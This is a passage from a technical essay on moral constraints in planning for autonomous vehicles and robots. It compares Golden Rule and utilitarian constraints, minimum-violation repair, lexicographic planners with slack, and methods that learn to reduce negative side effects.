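The results depend heavily on the correspondence and impact functions. When Nashed and colleagues replaced the impact functions with uniform probabilities, the car always continued, at every tolerance, under both the Golden Rule and utilitarianism. The forecast for other drivers is then the same whatever the car does, so the constraint cannot favour one action over another. With uniform correspondence functions, no plan satisfied the Golden Rule below a tolerance of 60. Uniform impact functions are the more dangerous mistake, because the program still returns a plan and the car appears to comply.

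These models also require a lot of computation. With 100 states for the car, 100 for each of four drivers and two actions, the published bounds are about 2.4 billion operations to build the Golden Rule constraint and 4.8 billion to build the utilitarian one. A veil over one feature needs 120,000. In practice, the planner produced policies for a problem of about this size in under a second, because most transitions are impossible and it can skip them. The timing tests went up to 14 cars with over 1,700 states each. Building the constraints often took longer than solving the program.

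Nashed and colleagues found that raising the tolerance does not always lower the price of morality, even when it changes the policy. The price is the largest loss in any state, so if the constraint delays the car by 3 steps in one state and 2 in another, and a higher tolerance removes only the second delay, the car drives better but the price is still 3. A developer who watches only the price could therefore miss changes in how the car treats other drivers. For the Golden Rule and utilitarianism, a higher tolerance only adds permitted actions, so the price can stay level but should not rise. Nashed and colleagues also note that these two theories lead to different policies at every stage except the last, when the car always continues.

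### A car that complies by staying at home

The realizability test checks only whether some policy satisfies the moral principle, so the hospital robot that waits at the pharmacy forever passes it. Svegliato and colleagues introduced the test for cases where an ethical framework is "mutually exclusive with completing its task", but their definition does not mention the task.

Their own driving model provides another example. At any location, the car can turn onto a road or stay where it is. Suppose the developer forbids every road state. Turning onto a road leads to a forbidden state, so its count must be zero. Staying leads back to the same location, which is not forbidden, so the constraint allows it. With all other counts at zero, the flow equation at home is

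x(home, stay) = 1 + γ · x(home, stay),

and the solution is x(home, stay) = 1/(1 − γ). This is a feasible plan, and also the only one, so the solver returns it as the optimal moral policy.

The principle for forbidden states covers even roads the car never enters, where it may have no permitted action, whereas the constraint that the solver enforces leaves those roads out. The duties principle doesn't have this problem because it adds up the expected penalties from the starting location, and a car that stays at home incurs none. The system therefore counts as realizable no matter how heavily the developer penalises driving.

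A developer may not notice the problem from the price of morality either. Each stay takes 120 seconds, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the policy of never leaving home has a value of −1,200 seconds. If the amoral trip has a value of −600 seconds, the loss from staying home is 100%, close to the 94.43% for the car that took a long detour but arrived. With a discount factor of 0.99 the loss would be 1,900%, which a developer would be more likely to question.

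If the developer forbids only the roads into the destination, the best plan is to drive around the permitted streets forever. This is because turning onto a mile-long city street, accelerating to the speed limit and cruising to the end takes 154 seconds over three steps, whereas three stays take 360 seconds.

A developer can tell this failure from a true lack of acceptable policies by also solving the goal-directed program. If the task is the problem, only the discounted program has a solution.

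### Redesign, or the smallest violation

Svegliato and colleagues advise developers in this position to reconsider the moral implications of the system, and to change the decision-making model or the ethical context if that is safe. Nashed and colleagues go further and call the possibility of having no plan a benefit, because it makes practitioners stop and ask whether their technical approach is right and whether an autonomous system is the right solution at all. I find no comparable prompt in the utilitarian constraint, which would have returned a plan even for the accident-prone roadworks.

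 A warning of this kind helps most while the designers still have time to act on it.

A car already on the road may have no such time. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) write in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that a fully compliant trajectory may not exist because other road users break the rules, because the specifications are too strict or because the designers' assumptions are wrong. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) also states that guaranteeing compliance with every rule under all conditions is generally infeasible, and concludes that planners need a "formally justifiable violation".

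The usual method has two stages. The planner first finds the smallest violation that any plan requires, and then finds the best plan for the task with that violation fixed. For the duties constraint, let v be the amount by which the plan exceeds the tolerance:

```
Stage 1   minimise     v
          subject to   flow constraints, with arrival at the goal
                       x(s, a) ≥ 0,  v ≥ 0
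                       Σ x(s, a) · T(s, a, s′) · p(s′) ≤ τ + v

Stage 2   minimise     expected task cost
          subject to   flow constraints, with arrival at the goal
                       x(s, a) ≥ 0
                       Σ x(s, a) · T(s, a, s′) · p(s′) ≤ τ + v*
```

Here v* is the smallest v from stage 1. If some plan stays within the tolerance, v* is 0 and stage 2 is the ordinary program.

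In the hospital robot example, if the way round is closed and no disturbances are allowed, every delivery goes through the ward and wakes one patient, so v* is 1. Delivering at once and waiting 50 minutes first therefore tie in Stage 1. Stage 2 removes the waiting, so the delivery takes 4 minutes.

Commercial solvers automate this repair. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* describes an option that finds the smallest relaxation of an infeasible model, adds a constraint that keeps the relaxation at that size, and then restores the original objective. *CPXXfeasopt and CPXfeasopt* describes an equivalent option in IBM's solver.

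The repair depends on making arrival a constraint, because in the discounted program the robot could achieve zero violation by never leaving the pharmacy. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, avoid this by requiring the car to reach its goal. Among the trajectories that reach it, they select those that break the rules least, and then the fastest of those. They measure rule-breaking roughly by how long the car breaks each rule, weighted by the rule's priority. If a blockage closes the right lane, the car can leave the lane for as long as it needs to get past.

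Halder and colleagues instead treat progress as one of the ranked rules. Their car approaches a broken-down vehicle, and the rules are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane, in that order. The best of their five example trajectories leaves the lane briefly and returns. Another stays in lane but makes little progress and ranks fourth. It would rank first if staying in lane came before progress.

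### What the repair concedes

A repaired plan still fails the original moral principle. Stage 1 replaces that pass-or-fail test with a scale that ranks some immoral policies above others. Halder and colleagues recognise that such a plan needs further justification, so they want a safety operator or an automated verification system to approve each intentional violation. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

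The developer also has to decide how to measure the smallest violation. One measure, which Gurobi offers, is a weighted count of broken constraints. Another is the sum of the amounts by which constraints are broken. If one plan exceeds a single limit by 3 and another exceeds two limits by 1 each, the first plan is better by count and the second is better by sum. With several duties, the developer must again put different wrongs on a common scale. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) lets the planner trade off only rules of equal priority, so no amount of compliance with lesser rules can excuse breaking a greater one.

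Fixing the total number of disturbances also doesn't determine how they are distributed among patients. Waking one patient twice and waking two patients once each both count as two disturbances, so stage 2 selects the first plan if it is quicker.

The largest concession is that the task must go ahead however large the smallest violation is. If every route wakes at least 20 patients, the robot still takes a route that wakes 20. The repair thus makes any principle always allow the least bad option, as the utilitarian constraint already did. A developer can set a limit by giving some constraints, such as a ban on collisions, an infinite penalty, so that Gurobi's solver never relaxes them. But then there may again be no plan, and the machine needs a safe way to stop.

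Whether to repair the plan or abandon the task depends on the consequences of not doing the task, which the moral constraint doesn't represent. A hospital might accept waking a patient to deliver an urgent antibiotic but not to deliver clean towels, yet the two-stage program produces the same plan for both.

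## Race and rescue planners that put the task first and allow a slack

The two-stage repair first makes the moral violation as small as possible and then looks for the fastest delivery. A planner that ranks the task first reverses this order, and the slack is how much task value it will give up to improve the next objective. Researchers have tested this on simulated racing cars, rescue vehicles and hybrid cars. Their lower-ranked objectives are mostly ones such as saving fuel and driving smoothly, but reducing a moral violation can be a lower-ranked objective too.

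With three costs in order of importance, the planner solves three programs:

```
Program 1   minimise cost 1    subject to   flow constraints
Program 2   minimise cost 2    subject to   flow constraints

cost 1 ≤ V1 + δ1
Program 3   minimise cost 3    subject to   flow constraints

cost 1 ≤ V1 + δ1

cost 2 ≤ V2 + δ2
```

Here V1 and V2 are the best values from the first two programs, and δ1 and δ2 are the slacks. The robot follows the plan from the last program. If both slacks are zero, the order is strictly lexicographic, so each later objective only breaks ties among the plans that are best on the earlier ones.

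Operations researchers have ranked goals like this since the 1960s, calling it preemptive goal programming. Mitten (1974) and Sobel (1975) brought rankings into dynamic programming, and Mouaddib (2004) applied a strict ranking to MDPs with several objectives. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) found a strict order too rigid, because it forbids taking even a minimal risk for a large saving. They added slack and let the order depend on the state. In their example, a car that can drive itself on some roads may take up to 10 seconds longer per trip, on average, to use more of those roads. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, by Wray and Zilberstein, extends the model to machines that cannot observe their state directly.

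### The hospital robot with three minutes to spare

Suppose the hospital ranks minutes first and disturbances second. The first program finds the ward route, which takes 4 minutes. With a slack of 3 minutes, the second program is

```
minimise     w
subject to   w + r = 1
             4w + 10r + h ≤ 7
             w, r, h ≥ 0
```

Replacing r by 1 − w turns the time limit into w ≥ 0.5 + h/6, so the smallest possible w is 0.5, with no waiting. This is the same even mixture of routes as under the earlier limit of half a disturbance, and deliveries take 7 minutes on average. Each minute of slack, up to six, removes another sixth of a disturbance.

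Like that limit, the slack applies only to the average. Half of the deliveries take 6 minutes longer than the best time, which is twice the slack. A hospital that needs every delivery within 7 minutes would have to forbid the way round.

A slack of more than 6 minutes creates a different problem, because the robot can waste time. With a slack of 9, it can go round every time and still have 3 minutes left. The second program doesn't penalise spending them at the pharmacy, so deliveries in 10 and 13 minutes are equally good. Miura and colleagues note that optimal policies can differ in their higher-ranked costs for this reason. The hospital can avoid the waste by running one more program, which minimises minutes again while holding disturbances at zero.

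### Filtering actions state by state

Wray and colleagues do not solve this series of programs. Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, builds on ordinary value iteration, which updates the value of each state from the values of its successors until the numbers settle. It works through the objectives in order:

1. It computes the best value of every state for the first objective, and the value of each action there if the machine behaves as well as possible afterwards.
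2. In each state, it deletes every action whose value is worse than the best by more than a local slack η.
3. It runs value iteration for the second objective with the remaining actions, filters them again, and continues down the list.

The local slack η must be small enough that the total loss does not exceed the total slack δ. If every step loses at most η, the losses discounted by a factor γ per step add up to at most η + γη + γ²η + …, which equals η/(1 − γ). Wray and colleagues therefore set η = (1 − γ)δ. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a total slack of 3 minutes, the local slack is 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds.

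On a 3,608-state road map of part of New York, the algorithm took 16,219 seconds, only about 12% longer than the 14,522 seconds for ordinary value iteration on a weighted sum of the objectives. A version for graphics processors took 526 seconds.

But the filter sets slack aside for a loss at every step, including steps where the machine loses nothing. According to Miura and colleagues, *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) shows that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Suppose a robot could avoid waking a ward of sleeping patients by taking a single 3-minute detour at the start of a delivery. A total slack of 3 minutes allows the detour, but the filter deletes it because it exceeds the 18 seconds allowed at each step. The robot then wakes everyone in the ward, however many patients there are.

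A larger local slack would keep the detour, but it would no longer protect the total. Imagine a corridor with ten junctions. At each junction, a 1-minute detour spares one patient, and the hospital allows 3 extra minutes in all. This is a shortest path problem without discounting, so 1 − γ is zero and the formula gives no usable local slack. The designer has to pick one by hand:

| Method | Extra minutes | Patients woken |
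|---|---|---|
| Filter, local slack below 1 minute | 0 | 10 |
| Filter, local slack of 1 minute or more | 10 | 0 |
| Best plan with a total slack of 3 minutes | 3 | 7 |

The filter treats all ten junctions alike, so no local slack produces the best plan. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022), which arranges objectives in a graph instead of a list, therefore describes this kind of filtering as an approximation.

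The two approaches agree when the slack is zero. A plan that loses nothing on the first objective must take a best action in every state it visits, and a filter with no local slack keeps exactly those actions.

### A series of constrained programs

Pineda and colleagues' method solves the series of programs set out above. It limits the total cost from the start, so in the corridor the solver has a single allowance of 3 minutes, which it can use at any three junctions. Each program after the first is a constrained shortest path problem and remains linear. According to *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017), Pineda and colleagues showed that the conversion also works in reverse, so a constrained MDP can be rewritten as a sequence of ranked problems with slack.

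A full linear program is large because it has an unknown for every action in every state. Miura and colleagues therefore solve each program with I-dual, a search method from Trevizan and colleagues that builds the program gradually. I-dual starts with a few states and treats those at the edge of the explored area as temporary goals, each with an estimate of the remaining cost. It solves this small program, explores the edge states that the current best plan would reach, and repeats until the plan no longer ends at the edge. The result is optimal as long as no estimate exceeds the true remaining cost.

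Miura and colleagues add a way to get better estimates. The first program has no bounds on other costs, so a standard search algorithm for ordinary shortest path problems can solve it. They used modified versions of two such algorithms, LRTDP and LAO\*, that also keep lower limits on the other costs during the search. I-dual then uses these limits as its estimates in the later programs.

### Races, rescues and hybrid engines

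Miura and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem.

| Problem | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | Steps to the finish | Changes of velocity | Entering unsafe locations |
| Search and rescue | Time to rescue a survivor | Fuel | |
| Hybrid car | Travel time | Energy | Switching the engine on or off |

The racing car can change its speed by at most 1 in each of two directions, which gives it nine actions. The rescue vehicle searches a square grid. One survivor's location is known, and some other locations have a 5%, 10% or 20% chance of holding another. The hybrid car chooses both its route between towns in Massachusetts and the stretches on which its petrol engine charges the battery.

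The search-and-rescue problem originally capped fuel at half of what the vehicle would use if it minimized only time, and this cap took priority over time. The ranked version instead puts time ahead of fuel. The racetrack problem ranks safety below speed and smooth driving, so adapting either benchmark for ethical use requires care with the order of priorities.

To compare plan quality, Miura and colleagues varied the slacks and plotted the resulting costs. In search and rescue, the costs jumped suddenly under the state-by-state filter, while the optimal plans traded time for fuel gradually. On the racetrack with no obstacles, the filter never gave up any time to improve the other two costs, yet those costs were about the same as in the optimal plans. On the other two tracks, both methods reached similar values, but the filter's results fluctuated more. The filter therefore worsened the plans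 far less here than it could in the worst case. However, the comparison covers only a few instances and uses the same slack values for both methods, although a total slack of 1 is a stricter limit than a local slack of 1.

Some fluctuation is normal even for optimal plans with three objectives. Suppose the hospital robot's third objective is to save battery charge, and the ward route uses 1 unit while the way round uses 3. With no slack on minutes, the robot takes the ward route. With 6 minutes of slack, it goes round to avoid disturbances. More slack on the first objective makes the result on the third worse, because the planner uses that slack to improve the second.

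The table gives planning times in seconds for the racetracks and the hybrid car. Where there are two slacks, both have the value shown.

| Problem | Slack | Full program | I-dual | I-dual with LAO\* | States in full program | States generated with LAO\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open track | 0.1 | 362 | 23 | 26 | 74,636 | 1,952 |
| Open track | 5 | 884 | 19 | 26 | 74,636 | 1,885 |
| Symmetric track | 0.1 | 58 | 379 | 45 | 61,862 | 3,161 |
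| Symmetric track | 5 | 247 | 145 | 55 | 61,862 | 4,336 |
| Third track | 0.1 | 54 | 160 | 53 | 14,270 | 7,039 |
| Third track | 5 | 159 | 60 | 18 | 14,270 | 6,114 |
| Amherst to Northampton | 1 | 195 | 83 | 68 | 34,777 | 2,605 |
| Northampton to Holyoke | 1 | 84 | 49 | 41 | 34,945 | 2,241 |

Search saves the most time when most of the states are irrelevant. It generated fewer than a tenth of them on the open track. On the third track it needed about half, and with a small slack it was no faster than the full program. The better estimates matter most on the symmetric track, where, with the smallest slack, plain I-dual took more than six times as long as the full program.

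The three search variants reduced computation the most in search and rescue. On a grid of 25 squares, the full program solved none of the random instances within an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory, while the search variants solved between 17 and 28 of the 30 instances in each setting. When the full state space had almost 90 million states, the variants generated a few thousand on average.

### Why the best plan may be random

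With a limit of 7 minutes, a hospital robot that is not allowed to randomise must always take the ward route, which wakes twice as many patients as necessary and leaves all 3 minutes of slack unused. Miura and colleagues give an example of the same form with two paths. The first path has a penalty of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the second path has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second path with probability 0.3.

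The planner needs little randomness. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints, not counting the constraints that keep the unknowns from being negative. The flow equations account for one action in each state the robot visits, and each bound on a total cost allows at most one more. A planner with three ranked costs has two bounds in its last program, so it needs to choose at random in at most two states, out of thousands on the racetrack.

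With no slack, the planner does not need to choose actions at random, because filtering leaves an ordinary shortest path problem with fewer actions. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) likewise find that optimal policies under a strict ranking keep many desirable properties of ordinary optimal policies, while optimal policies for constrained MDPs do not.

Some designers prefer deterministic policies anyway. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) considers only deterministic policies, on the grounds that they are easier to explain and more reliable in safety-critical work such as aircraft operations. But the best deterministic policy can be much harder to find, as in the example of a corridor with three unequal detours.

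| Detour | Extra minutes | Patients spared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the slack is 4 minutes. If the robot may randomise, the planner starts with A, the detour that spares the most patients per minute. It uses the remaining minute on B by taking that detour with probability one half, and the robot spares 6.5 patients on average. Without randomisation, a plan that includes A spares only 5 patients, because no other detour fits into the remaining minute. The best deterministic plan takes B and C instead and spares 6.

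The planner can't find this plan by ranking the detours, and may have to compare combinations of them, whose number doubles with every junction. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Pineda and colleagues used an earlier result for constrained MDPs to show that finding the best deterministic policy for a ranked problem with slack is also NP-hard. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) proves a similar result for a machine that must reach its target with the highest possible probability and then keep its cost below a given figure. The proof shows that a fast method for this problem could also decide whether a network has a path that visits every point exactly once, which is itself NP-hard.

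A designer who accepts a near-optimal plan has more options. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2022) covers constrained problems in which few of the states at any one time can lead to the same later states. It shows that these problems are NP-hard even when the machine plans only two steps ahead, and gives an algorithm that finds near-optimal deterministic policies for them in polynomial time.

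### Why a robot with the task first still arrives

Miura and colleagues prove that a ranked shortest path problem has an optimal policy that is proper, so that the machine reaches its goal with probability 1, under two assumptions:

- At least one proper policy exists.
- Every policy that is not proper has an infinite cost on the first objective, counted from the start.

The first assumption holds for the hospital robot because the robot can drive to the patient's room. The second holds because waiting forever takes infinitely many minutes.

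The proof adds one objective at a time. With only the first objective, this is an ordinary shortest path problem, for which Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved the result in 1991. Adding the second objective introduces a bound on the first cost. The best plan for the first objective stays within that bound, whatever the slack, so the second program has a feasible plan. The second cost cannot fall without limit, so the program has a best plan. (Disturbances cannot fall below zero. If a loop had a negative second cost, each lap would still add to the first cost, so the bound would limit the number of laps.) The best plan keeps the first cost within its bound, so that cost is finite. A plan that might never reach the goal would have an infinite first cost, so the best plan reaches the goal with probability 1. The same steps work for each further objective, because the best plan of each program satisfies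 all the bounds of the next.

A ranked problem of this kind therefore always has a solution, whereas a fixed bound can be too tight for any plan to satisfy. The proof also shows that arrival depends only on the first bound. The robot would cause no disturbances by waiting at the pharmacy forever, but no finite slack allows an infinite delay. Miura and colleagues find it convenient for modelling that only the first bound matters for arrival, because some costs, such as a penalty for hitting objects, are zero in most states. Moral costs are often zero in most states too. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use a ranking with slack to reduce a machine's harmful side effects.

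The guarantee protects the task but not the patients. With no slack, the robot drives through the ward on every delivery. The program would produce the same plan even if the robot injured patients there instead of waking them, because avoiding harm can never add more time than the slack allows, however serious the harm is.

### What goes wrong when the moral cost comes first

A hospital might respond by minimizing disturbances first and minutes second. The second assumption then fails, because a robot that never leaves the pharmacy disturbs no one and so has zero cost on the first objective. Miura and colleagues note that a proper optimal policy may not exist when there are loops with zero cost on the first objective.

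The hospital may not notice this at first, because while the way round is open, going round and waiting forever both cause no disturbances, and going round is better on the second objective, minutes. If building work closes the way round again, every delivery will wake one patient. With a slack of less than one disturbance, no proper policy then satisfies the first bound, and the best policy is to stay at the pharmacy forever.

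This failure does not appear in the linear program, because its flow constraints allow only plans that arrive. It returns the same 4-minute delivery through the ward as the two-stage repair. If value iteration starts with all values at zero, the robot never leaves the pharmacy, because waiting there adds nothing to the value, which stays at zero. The two methods usually agree, but here they solve different problems because value iteration does not require arrival.

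The hospital could restore the guarantee by treating delay as a moral harm in its own right. If each minute counts as 0.01 disturbances, a delivery through the ward counts as 1.04 disturbances, one by the way round as 0.10, and never delivering as infinitely many. The robot then goes through the ward only when it can't go round. However, any penalty above zero for each minute makes never delivering infinitely bad, so the robot would still wake a patient to deliver towels, as it does under the two-stage repair. To let it give up on the towels, the hospital would have to set a finite moral penalty for not delivering them.

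### Ranking the worst moment before the total

All the costs so far are totals, so a plan with a low total cost can still include a single severe event. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, December 2025) lets the planner minimise the worst cost of any single step first and a total cost second.

The robot's best next action depends on the highest cost of any step so far, as well as on its location. Avoiding a step that costs 30 gains nothing if an earlier step cost 90, but it helps if the worst step so far cost 20. Zhang and colleagues add the highest cost so far to the state, so that value iteration works again.

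This kind of cost always violates the second assumption of the theorem. No step in a run, however long, can cost more than the model's most costly step, so even a robot that never arrives has a finite first cost. It may therefore circle forever among low-cost cells rather than cross a high-cost one to reach its goal. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a deadline. In their first test, the robot has 200 steps to arrive and incurs a cost of 1,000,000 if it doesn't.

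The test takes place on a small grid where the robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. Every cell has a cost of 20 except the two gateways between the left and right sides, which have costs of 90 and 30. The robot takes the gateway with the lower cost. In the published run, it enters that cell five times, since only the first visit adds to the total cost. In the second test, the robot also has to visit certain cells in a given order and avoid another, and the total cost serves as a second objective. The robot uses the same gateway.

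Zhang and colleagues require the robot to complete its mission with probability 1, but no plan can guarantee this on a slippery grid with a 200-step deadline, because an unlucky series of slips can always use up the steps. The penalty for failure still leaves very little room for added risk. The planner chooses the gateway with a cost of 30 over the one with a cost of 90 only if doing so raises the chance of failure by at most about 0.006%.

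For the ranking, they use a state-by-state filter like that of Wray and colleagues, with a small tolerance at every step. Over 200 steps, the losses could add up to 200 times that tolerance. A tolerance of zero avoids this, but then the planner cannot accept even a slightly worse step in exchange for a much lower total.

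## Robots that finish their task and then reduce side effects

The race and rescue planners ranked costs that were in their models from the start, but a planner cannot reduce a harm that its model leaves out. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposes a way to add such harms to the model once the machine is in use. The paper defines a negative side effect as an undesired effect of the machine's actions that its designers did not model. Its standard example is a robot that has to push a box across a room as fast as possible. The robot's model does not include the rug on the floor, so the robot pushes the box over it and dirties it.

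The robot's assigned task stays the first objective, with a slack δ, and reducing side effects becomes the second. If C(s, a) is the task cost of an action and N(s, a) is the penalty for its side effects, the two programs are

```
Program 1   minimise     Σ x(s, a) · C(s, a)
            subject to   flow constraints,  x(s, a) ≥ 0

Program 2   minimise     Σ x(s, a) · N(s, a)
            subject to   flow constraints,  x(s, a) ≥ 0
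                         Σ x(s, a) · C(s, a) ≤ V1 + δ
```

where V1 is again the best value of the first program.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) keeps the task objective separate from the side-effect objective, for much the same reasons that Svegliato and colleagues use a separate constraint. The time to push a box and the price of cleaning a rug have different units, and engineers can add a penalty to a deployed robot without changing the part of the model that already works.

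### The smallest slack that avoids all harm

*Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) describes how a planner can estimate the slack it needs. The planner solves the task twice, first with every action available and then without the actions that cause side effects. The difference between the two objective values is the smallest slack that avoids all the side effects. For the hospital robot this is 6 minutes. If no plan completes the task without the harmful actions, the procedure returns infinite slack.

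This estimate does not show whether avoiding the harm is worth the added task cost. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an example in which a slack of half the task cost removes all harm, while a slack of a quarter leaves an expected penalty of 3. A robot with the larger slack will use all of it, although its user might prefer to accept the penalty. They leave this trade-off to the user.

Their estimate of the slack also conflicts with how they apply it, a problem the paper does not mention. They use the state-by-state filter of Wray and colleagues, under which a robot can use up the whole slack only on a trip that never ends. But the estimated slack is the smallest loss that lets the robot avoid all harm, so the filter deletes at least one action from every harmless plan unless avoiding harm requires no loss.

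Their simulated robots did reduce side effects, so either the software applies the slack differently or the robots could avoid much of the harm without doing the task less well. A single bound on the total, as in Program 2, avoids this problem.

### Learning the penalty from feedback

At first the robot has no values for N(s, a). It collects feedback, trains a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict the penalty in situations without feedback, and plans again. The feedback can take six forms.

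| Feedback | What the robot records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for actions picked at random | People can rarely state an exact penalty |
| Strict approval | A fixed penalty for any harmful action | Mild and severe harm look the same |
| Lenient approval | A fixed penalty for severely harmful actions only | Mild harm looks like no harm |
| Corrections | A fixed penalty for every action except the one the person chose | Harmless alternatives look harmful |
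| Demonstrations | A fixed penalty wherever its own plan differs from the person's | Harmless differences look harmful, and places outside the demonstration have no data |
| Exploration | The penalty that follows each action it tries | Most of the data come from around its usual route |

Suppose a nurse stops the hospital robot at the ward door and sends it round by the garden, and the robot wrongly infers that an equally quiet route past the laundry is also harmful. If it later needs that route, it may waste slack avoiding it. Underestimating harm is worse for the patients, since a robot that has learned from lenient approval will keep causing mild harm even when it has enough slack to avoid it.

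Strict approval can lead the robot to choose a more harmful route when every route does some harm. In the box-pushing test, the penalty for each push is 5 over one kind of surface and 10 over another. Suppose the robot can cross four squares of the first kind or three of the second. The true penalties are 20 and 30. After strict approval, the robot assigns 10 to every harmful push, so it estimates the penalties as 40 and 30 and takes the second route.

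A robot that learns by exploring needs no supervisor, but it has to cause some harm to discover it. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using a simulator for risky settings such as driving. Somebody has to build the penalties into that simulator, though, and could get them wrong.

### Boxes and puddles

The 2022 paper tests the method on two simulated problems, each with five layouts on a 15-by-15 grid. In the first, the robot pushes a box, each action takes one unit of time, and the surfaces have the penalties above. In the second, a car drives to a destination. Each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, which has a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 if not.

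The experiments compared robots that learn about side effects with one that ignores them and one that knows all of them in advance. Learning from corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval reduced the penalty significantly with 500 samples, while lenient approval did less well because it missed the mild side effects. Demonstrations did not always minimise the harm, however many the robot received. One reason is that the robot cannot follow a demonstrated detour that exceeds the slack. The three exploration strategies, which took a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, performed about equally well. They mostly covered the area around the usual route, but this is often where the robot most needs to know about side effects.

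More slack tended to lower the penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimated minimum and found that the task cost hardly changed. The estimated minimum was typically within 15% of the task cost, so avoiding harm in these problems added little to the task cost.

They also tested a weighted sum, which subtracts 0.8 times the predicted harm from the task reward. It performed poorly with penalties learned from random queries, but much better with a perfect model of the side effects. The poor performance is weak evidence against weighted sums in general. Slowing down over a puddle lowers the task reward by 1 and avoids a penalty of at least 5, so with correct penalties any weight above 0.2 makes the car slow down. Errors in the learned penalties, or the measure of harm adapted from earlier work, probably explain the poor performance better than the weighting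 does.

The learning problem was also easy. The car learns from three features with at most eight combinations: its speed, whether there is a puddle and whether a pedestrian is nearby. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's description of its state, it learned less well, because the same speed was sometimes harmful and sometimes not. The surface type was just as important for the box. This is a serious limitation, since a designer who overlooked the rug may well have given the robot no way to represent one.

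### When every plan does some harm

If the robot can't avoid the harm within the slack, it completes its task anyway and causes as little harm as the slack allows. This happens when a harmless plan exists but its task cost is higher than the user accepts, or when every plan that completes the task is harmful and the estimated slack is infinite. In both cases, the user has to choose the slack. An infinite slack would remove the bound on the task cost, so the robot could avoid dirtying the rug by leaving the box where it is.

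For box-pushing problems with no harmless path, the authors set the slack at 15% of the task cost. Most kinds of feedback worked about as well as before, but strict approval did worse. They acknowledge that a new plan may not help much when harm is unavoidable, as in a room where the rug covers the entire floor. They say an earlier method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh stops the machine in such cases. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) suggests that users may accept the machine as it is once they learn that the side effects are unavoidable.

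The 2022 paper also offers the alternative of changing the robot's surroundings. The robot shows a designer some of its planned routes, and the designer picks the change that reduces the penalty most after subtracting the cost of the change. The box-pushing room had 24 possible changes, such as moving a vase, removing the rug or covering it with a protective sheet. After seeing at most five routes, the designer found a change that avoided the side effects, even with no slack on the task.

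In a third test problem, a car drives on a 25-by-15 grid with potholes. Driving fast through a shallow pothole has a penalty of 2, and driving fast through a deep one has a penalty of 5. The changes the designer can consider include filling potholes and lowering the speed limit. With a slack of 25% of the task cost, the car avoided all side effects once the designer had seen ten routes and could evaluate every change, but some remained when the designer could evaluate only four changes. Feedback alone did not help here because the car's state contained its location but nothing about potholes.

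### Who should choose the slack

A slack of 15% determines how much inconvenience one person must accept to spare another. It also produces odd results when it is a percentage of the task cost. If a robot would need a 3-minute detour to avoid waking a patient, it takes the detour on a 60-minute round, where it has 9 minutes to spare, but not on a 10-minute delivery, where it has 1.5, even though the patient's interest in sleeping is the same.

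Saisubramanian and colleagues usually base the slack on the user's preferences. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) reports a survey on what users accept, with 183 valid responses about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall and 183 about a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes or brakes sharply. Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted as few as possible. They were generally willing to accept a longer route to avoid them, especially for the car.

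These results support giving the robot some slack, but they concern harms that mostly affect the user. A passenger who accepts a bumpy ride to save time feels the bumps, but if the passenger accepts splashing, it is a pedestrian who gets wet, with no say in the slack. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that a machine needs to consider its effects on others explicitly. Setting the slack would then mean asking the people who bear the harm as well as those who want the task done.

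The 2022 paper proposes showing the user several plans with different slacks. A hospital manager could then at least see the options instead of guessing a percentage.

### Serious harm and the limits of the method

If the task ranks first, the robot avoids injuring someone only when it can do so within the slack, which seems wrong. The usual reply is that Saisubramanian and colleagues never intended the method for such cases, and their 2022 paper supports this. It limits the method to side effects that are "undesirable, but not safety-critical", that always follow from the same actions in the same states, and that do not prevent the robot from completing its task. It adds that the ranking may have to change for safety-critical harm, because people would then expect the machine to put avoiding harm before the task. The three-page extended abstract of 2020 does not state this limit, and it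 calls splashing a pedestrian severe but still ranks avoiding it below the task.

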